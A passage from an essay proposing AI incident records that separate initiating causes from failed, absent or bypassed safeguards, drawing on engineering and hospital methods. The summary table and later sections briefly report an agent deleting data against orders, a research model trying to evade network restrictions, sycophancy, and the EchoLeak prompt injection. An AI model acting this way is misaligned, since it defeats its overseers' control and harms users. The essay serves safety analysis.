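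| Tesla, Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot steers out of its lane | Driver: failed (attention monitoring was ineffective). Crash cushion: absent | Robustness, perhaps assurance | Attention monitoring |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Combined training changes reward sycophancy | Launch review: failed at the decision. Rollback: held, after some exposure | Specification, perhaps assurance | Sycophancy test before release |
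| Replit, July 2025 | Agent runs a deletion it had orders not to make | Approval of commands: absent. Separation from live data: absent. Backups: unknown | Specification, assurance or both | Approval of destructive commands |
| OpenAI research model, September 2026 | Model tries to get past its network restrictions | Restrictions: failed. Automatic stop: failed after detection worked. Later stop: held | Assurance, perhaps specification | Time allowed for stopping a model |

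## Ways to record the cause and the safeguard separately

Car makers and hospitals use forms that record a fault separately from the check that should have caught it. The forms weren't designed for AI, and people filling them in still sometimes list missing safeguards as causes. But they include most of what a better AI incident record would need.

### Why a fault arose and why it escaped

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list in advance the ways a product or process could fail. They rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for *severity* (how bad the effects would be), *occurrence* (how likely the cause is) and *detection* (how likely the existing checks are to miss it).

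Engineers used to multiply the three ratings into a "risk priority number". Suppose two pharmacy chains both rate an overdose 8 for severity. At one chain, the model often misreads doses (10 for occurrence), but a good checker catches nearly all its mistakes (2 for detection). At the other, the model rarely makes mistakes (2), but nobody checks its work (10). Both chains get 160, although one needs a better model and the other needs a checker. An "action priority" has now replaced this number in the car industry's handbook, according to VDA QMC's summary of the changes, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023).

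Coders couldn't simply copy the detection rating into an incident record. The rating table *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA* gives the worst score, 10, both when a check can't find the problem and when there is no check. An incident record should distinguish the two because they need different repairs. In design work, detection also usually means finding a flaw before release. The current handbook has a supplement on "monitoring and system response", according to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, and that is closer to monitoring an AI system in use.

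The 8D ("eight disciplines") method is for problems that have already happened. Ford described it to the US road safety regulator in its *EA23-002 Attachment* (2024), during an investigation into fractured engine valves. In the fourth step, a team looks for both the root cause and the *escape point*, the place closest to the source of the problem where someone should have detected and contained it but didn't. The team later fixes the root cause and improves the controls at the escape point.

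The words "should have" mean that an escape point, like a missing safeguard, depends on what people expected. But each problem has only one escape point, so if both the dose checker and a pharmacist missed an overdose, the team would record the checker, because it came first. This keeps the list of missing safeguards short but leaves out the pharmacist.

A completed form shows how the method works in practice. In April 2023, a loose bolt on an engine's lifting bracket led to a near miss at a bus factory in Georgia. Cummins' *Corrective Action Report (8D)* (2023) records three engines with the fault at the factory and two more among 93 in a warehouse. The investigators answered three separate questions:

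| Question | Answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the process produce the defect? | An operator backed out the bolts because the bracket was out of line, then retightened them with an air tool that could run in reverse | Stop the tool from reversing, and train the operator |
| Why did the process not detect it? | Nobody inspected these bolts later on the line | Add a visual check at one station and a torque check at another |
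| Why did planning not predict it? | The planners had not considered this kind of failure | Add it to the FMEA |

This is much more useful than a single cause, because each answer needs a different repair. However, another part of the form gives different reasons for the defect: an uncertified operator was working at the station, and the factory had no process for approving this. The lack of an approval process is a missing safeguard, but Cummins listed it as a cause. So besides separate boxes, the people filling in the form need a rule like the one for bow tie diagrams, where a missing safeguard can't be listed as the threat.

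### Detection and recovery in hospitals

Hospitals had a problem with vocabulary before they had a common form. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, cite a survey that found 17 definitions of "error". They helped write the definitions for WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009), which sorts information about an incident into ten classes. Five of them concern what led to the incident and what people did about it:

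| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing factors and hazards | Things that played a part in the incident or raised its risk | A badly planned staff rota |
| Detection | Whatever led to the discovery of the incident | An alarm warns that a breathing tube has come loose |
| Mitigating factors | Whatever stopped or limited its progress towards harm | A nurse reconnects the tube |
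| Ameliorating actions | Steps to repair or compensate for harm | A surgeon sets a bone broken in a fall |
| Actions taken to reduce risk | Steps to prevent a repeat | The hospital starts regular equipment audits |

The framework separates causes from safeguards only when the safeguards worked, because its detection and mitigation classes don't cover failed ones. Detection, by definition, results in somebody discovering the incident, so an alarm that stayed silent doesn't fit that class. WHO gives the example of a breathing-circuit alarm with no battery backup and calls it a latent factor, which can contribute to a system failure. A coder following the framework would therefore put a working alarm under detection and a broken one among the contributing factors.

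The framework is better at handling safeguards that fail when nobody needs them. Suppose staff take a defibrillator to an emergency and discover that it doesn't work, but the patient doesn't need it. WHO calls this a "reportable circumstance", not a near miss. In barrier terms, the defibrillator failed but there was no demand on it. A hospital can record the broken machine without claiming that it harmed anyone.

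An incident can have several types. Runciman and colleagues would label an overdose from a wrongly set infusion pump as both "medication" and "equipment", so totals by type can count it twice. Users can choose a principal type, such as the one closest to the patient's injury, but this rule can draw attention away from the initial cause. If a patient taking a blood thinner slips at night and isn't hurt, the incident is a fall. If staff find the same patient unconscious the next morning, WHO suggests the type is likely to be "clinical management", with the fall as a contributing factor. Under the same rule, an AI incident database would often record the last missed safeguard as the principal type, because safeguards come between the fault and the harm.

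WHO described the framework as an incomplete classification, and others have since turned it into fields that coders can fill in. *Operationalising the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety* (Mitchell and Faris, 2018) adapted it for healthcare-related deaths in Australia and kept detection and mitigating factors as separate classes.

The Eindhoven model, which the Dutch researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf developed, has a place for both failed safeguards and successful ones. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) describes four parts, which could apply to the pharmacy as follows:

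1. *Initial failure*: the model reads 0.5 mg as 5 mg.
2. *Dangerous situation*: the wrong dose is in the order record, but nobody has taken it.
3. *Inadequate defences*: the dose checker, an official barrier, is offline.
4. *Recovery*: an assistant happens to know the patient, thinks the tablets look wrong, and stops the sale.

Recovery here means an informal rescue, usually by a person. Its phases of detection, diagnosis and correction resemble the detect, decide and act steps of a barrier. The Institute of Medicine recommends one list of root causes for failures and a similar but separate list for recoveries. The pharmacy could then learn both why the checker was offline and why the assistant noticed the mistake. A form with space only for failures would leave out the assistant, and the chain might replace her with a machine without realising that she had been catching mistakes.

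*Close Calls in Cyberspace*, by Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, proposes something similar for cybersecurity, sorting near misses partly by whether a person or a system stopped the attack.

### What AI incident schemes record

Among AI schemes, the Agent Incident Registry, which supplied the facts of the Replit case, comes closest to separating the cause from the safeguard. It contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Kumar and colleagues use different fields for what set an event off, who or what acted, and which guardrails were in place:

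- The *trigger* belongs to one of eight families, such as hidden instructions in a document, a malicious component, or an action by the agent with no attacker involved.
- The *causal role* shows whether the agent acted (380 records), the AI was the target (69), a person acted on its output (36), or somebody only got it to give a response (2).
- The *guardrail* fields describe the control, sort it into one or more of eleven kinds, and record whether anything bypassed it.
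- A separate field contains the *remediation*, or what people did afterwards.

"Causal role" here identifies who or what acted, which isn't quite what it means in a barrier analysis. "Agent acted" could apply to an agent that deleted a database or to a monitoring agent that wrongly shut one down. A coder would still have to decide whether the action started the problem or was a failed attempt to stop it.

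The main difficulty is that the sources don't report how the controls performed in 390 of the 487 records (80%). Kumar and colleagues therefore exclude control outcomes from their statistics and use the control descriptions only to help people find relevant cases. If a source doesn't mention a guardrail, the coder records "unknown". Recording "absent" instead would make it appear that at least four in five incidents had no guardrail. That finding would be convenient for a company that sells agent security products, and Kumar and colleagues disclose that they work for one.

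Coders using the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which Pittaras and McGregor developed for the AI Incident Database, mark each label "known" or "potential" to show how certain they are that it is relevant. A "potential" cause is therefore not necessarily less important than a "known" one. In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the labels were known and 51.32% were potential.

Coders gave these incidents an average of 3.78 technical failure causes each and had no separate field for safeguards. Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a system with "distributional bias" that nobody can correctly diagnose or fix because of "lack of transparency". The taxonomy lists both as failure causes, but the lack of transparency made the bias harder to find rather than creating it. The assurance label often describes the same sort of contribution.

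The taxonomy does handle evidence well. The coder links each label to passages in the news reports and adds comments explaining the choice, so another coder can check it. In one incident, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". A second coder can check whether a passage about the difficulty of translating Arabic dialects supports a label such as "limited training data".

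The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase to define serious incidents. The wording is broad enough to include an AI dose checker that failed to stop an overdose. But "direct" and "indirect" don't correspond to "cause" and "safeguard". If a model misreads a prescription and a pharmacist hands over the tablets, the model leads to the harm only indirectly, although its mistake is the initiating cause. The OECD has a separate category, *hazard*, for what could plausibly lead to an incident. A broken safeguard that nobody has needed yet would fit better in that category.

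Besides system and contextual factors, Ezell and colleagues have a third category, cognitive errors, meaning visible mistakes in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They apply all three to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers had shown that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The same facts fit a barrier analysis:

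| Fact about EchoLeak | In the scheme of Ezell and colleagues | In a barrier analysis |
|---|---|---|
| An email contains malicious instructions | Contextual factor | Initiating cause |
| The software around the model doesn't filter the instructions out | System factor | Failed or absent barrier |
| The model doesn't tell the instructions from a user's request, or obeys them anyway | Cognitive error | Failed barrier, if developers trained the model to resist such instructions |
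| The software doesn't block the private data from leaving | System factor | Failed or absent barrier |

The missing filters are system factors, but so are training mistakes that make a model misbehave without any attacker. The system factor total therefore has the same problem as the assurance total, because a reader can't tell how many factors started an incident and how many failed to stop one.

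Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open problem whether an incident taxonomy's categories can be mutually exclusive and cover every case without becoming too coarse to be useful. A single list of causes and safeguards probably can't do this, since most harmful incidents involve both. It is easier if each field records the answer to one question. A barrier can't both hold and fail on the same demand, so those states are mutually exclusive, and "unknown" covers cases where the coder can't tell. The initiating cause can still be hard to classify, but the coder no longer has to choose between recording it and recording a safeguard.

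### Why records of harm can't show how well safeguards work

A database of harm leaves out the incidents that safeguards prevent, so a monitor that misses only 1% of harmful outputs still appears as a failure in all of a company's incident records. Recording whether a safeguard failed or was absent doesn't remove this selection effect.

Suppose some pharmacies have a dose checker and others don't, and any misread dose that nobody stops leads to an overdose. Here are two possible situations:

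| | Good checker | Mediocre checker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misread doses the checker catches | 95% | 50% |
| Misread doses in pharmacies with a checker | 1,000 | 100 |
| Overdoses where the checker failed | 50 | 50 |
| Misread doses in pharmacies without one | 50 | 50 |
| Overdoses where the checker was absent | 50 | 50 |

In both situations, the database contains 100 overdoses, half with a failed checker and half with no checker. The good checker stops 950 overdoses, but the database doesn't include them, so a reader might wrongly conclude that checkers make no difference.

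How people find incidents can distort other totals too. In the Agent Incident Registry, 38% of records involve actual harm. But only 5 of the 285 records from research demonstrations or responsible disclosures of weaknesses involve harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the 38% mainly reflects the mix of sources, and warn that "controls that hold are seldom reported."

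Near misses supply some of the missing information. If the pharmacies with the good checker reported all 950 mistakes it caught and the 50 it missed, anyone could calculate its 5% failure rate. If they instead reported every overdose but only one in ten catches, the database would contain 50 failures and 95 catches, and the checker would seem to miss 34% of mistakes. That figure would be even higher if staff became too busy to report as many catches.

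The Institute of Medicine says that near misses may be 7 to 100 times as common as events that cause harm. In the AI Incident Database, coders marked only 15 of the 100 incidents in CSET's original scheme as near misses. If the other 85 all involved harm and the medical ratio applied to AI, there would be 595 to 8,500 corresponding near misses. Nobody knows whether the ratio applies, but the database surely contains only a small share of AI near misses. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

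Legal definitions may keep incident records focused on harm, since the OECD and EU definitions mostly cover harm that has happened. California's SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires developers of the most capable models to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk, but nobody has to be hurt. These reports could provide evidence about barriers that would never appear in a database of harms.

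A near miss doesn't prove that a safeguard worked. In the Institute of Medicine's definition, the absence of harm may be due to chance, prevention or mitigation. If an automated car runs a red light and the crossing is empty, no safeguard prevented a crash. The record should therefore include what prevented the harm, or "chance" if nothing did.

Comparing near misses with accidents is worthwhile only if they start in similar ways. Drupsteen (2013) says that they do, and that defence and recovery determine the outcome, but the evidence is less conclusive. The Institute of Medicine cites a railway study that found mostly similar causes, but says that nobody had firmly established the assumption in healthcare. In one study of medication errors, modest overdoses were more likely to cause harm than massive ones, because staff were more likely to give them. So a pharmacist may catch nearly every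 tenfold error but few twofold ones, and studying the catches would reveal little about the errors that get through. In a doctoral thesis on near misses, Woodier also found limited evidence that learning from them has made industries safer.

### A minimal record

The useful parts of these schemes fit together in a short record. It has one initiating cause and a separate row for each safeguard that people had reason to expect:

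| Field | What the coder enters | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating cause | One fault or event, marked known or potential | 8D's root cause, and the certainty marks in GMF |
| Expected safeguard | One row for each | The guardrail fields of the Agent Incident Registry |
| Source of the expectation | A law, contract, promise, procedure or custom that predates the incident | The "should have" in 8D's escape point |
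| Demand | Yes, no or unknown | WHO's reportable circumstance |
| State | Held, failed, bypassed, absent or unknown | The registry's bypass field and its treatment of silence |
| Evidence | A quotation and its source, or a note that no source mentions the safeguard | GMF's linked passages and the registry's supporting quotations |

Nobody has tested this combination, and it needs a few rules to work. Most importantly, a coder needs evidence to enter "absent", such as an inquiry's finding that a company never installed a required alarm. If the reports don't mention an alarm, the entry is "unknown".

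The coder can record a safeguard as "held" only if there was a demand on it, but can record it as "failed" even if there wasn't, as with the defibrillator. If the coder looks for expectations and finds none, they should enter "no applicable standard found" instead of leaving the list empty.

A coder who can't identify the initiating cause should enter "unknown", even if a failed safeguard is well documented. If two faults caused harm only in combination, the coder can enter the combination as one cause.

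Consider an invented incident. A hospital uses an AI agent to remove duplicate bookings from its scan list. One Sunday night, the agent treats patients with two hospital numbers as duplicates and cancels 212 genuine appointments. A receptionist notices the empty diary on Monday and manages to rebook 190 people that week. The other 22 wait more than a month, and one patient's cancer grows during the delay. The hospital publishes an inquiry. The record could look like this:

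**Initiating cause:** The agent mistook genuine bookings for duplicates and cancelled them (known, from the inquiry).

| Expected safeguard | Source of the expectation | Demand | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pauses after 50 cancellations | Vendor's contract | Yes | Bypassed | Inquiry: a technician turned the limit off in March to speed up a data transfer |
| Clerk reviews cancellations before patients get a text message | Hospital's written procedure | Yes | Unknown | No source mentions whether anyone reviewed them |
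| Nightly comparison with doctors' referrals restores missing bookings | Health service rule from the previous year | Yes | Absent | Inquiry: the hospital never set it up |
| Agent shuts down if it opens medical notes | Hospital's privacy assessment | No | Failed | Inquiry: the shutdown didn't work when engineers tested it later |

Under the three-part scheme, a coder might label this incident as robustness and assurance. The longer record shows that the hospital needs to turn a limit back on, set up a nightly comparison and repair a shutdown unrelated to the delayed scans. It also includes a question that somebody should ask the clerk.

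Suppose a newspaper quotes an expert who says a second AI should have checked the first, but no rule, promise or custom called for that check. The check doesn't get a row, though it could still be a good recommendation.

The receptionist prevented most of the long delays, but she doesn't have a row either, because nobody expected her to catch the mistake. Runciman and colleagues recommend learning from such rescues, and a database meant to support this should include a row for unplanned recovery.

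Totals across rows can also mislead, since an organisation with more rules will have more rows. It is better to report each kind of safeguard separately, for example that human review failed in 12 of the 40 incidents where there was a demand on it and its state is known. Because of the selection effect, this still isn't a failure rate for human review in general.

### What the extra fields would cost

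Pittaras and McGregor reported that their experts took 20 to 30 minutes to code an incident when they also had to create new labels, and about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. The AI Incident Database held 1,505 incidents in June 2026, so coding them all would take roughly 500 to 750 hours at the slower rate, or 75 to 125 at the faster one. The proposed record would probably take longer than GMF, because someone has to look for contracts, procedures and standards that predate each incident.

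Software could do some of this recording. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used language models to extract what people reportedly did after AI incidents. They started with 9,705 entries from three databases and could classify 6,893. Each entry was based on a single media article, and the resulting taxonomy doesn't show whether anyone carried out the reported responses or whether they worked. The same approach could find mentions of safeguards, but not facts that the article left out.

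Most safeguard fields would be marked "unknown", at least at first, which is a fair objection to the proposal. Coders of 487 agent incidents looked specifically for guardrails and found no control outcome in 80% of cases, so coders of ordinary news stories are unlikely to do much better. But "unknown" is still better than an assurance label based on a guess, and it lets readers calculate how much the missing information could matter. If 5 of 100 records list a safeguard as absent, 15 as present and 80 as "unknown", the true share without it is between 5% and 85%. That range is too wide to support any conclusion about how common the safeguard is.

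Companies often have better information. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs for each part of an agent, including the outputs of classifiers and other guardrails. Such logs could show whether a filter received a harmful request, flagged it or was switched off, which would establish both the demand on the safeguard and its state. Companies would have to keep the logs until someone asked for them. For example, the AI company Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies.

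People will disagree even with good records. *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals* (Smits, Janssen and de Vet, 2009) found only moderate agreement between analysts on the number and type of root causes. The kappa of 0.84 for compound AI systems came from much better documented incidents. The Agent Incident Registry has no measure of agreement. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly don't present the check as independent coding.

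They do have a good way to show how much disputed labels matter. They flagged 113 records in which the causal role was debatable. Among records where the agent acted, 33% involved actual harm, or 32% without the debatable records. Assigning the debatable records to make the figure as low and then as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%. Coders could flag disputed expectations and barrier states in the same way, so that readers could see whether a conclusion depends on them.

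Before anyone adopts the proposed record, two coders should independently fill it in for the same incidents, and their agreement should be measured separately for each field. They might agree well on whether a safeguard failed but poorly on whether anyone had reason to expect that safeguard. Clearer definitions could reduce disagreement on the first question, but disagreement on the second may reflect a real dispute about what companies owe the public.

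Coders could start with incidents that have an official investigation, a court record or a detailed company account. For the rest, they could record the initiating cause, add any safeguard a source describes, and mark the other fields "unknown" until someone publishes more.
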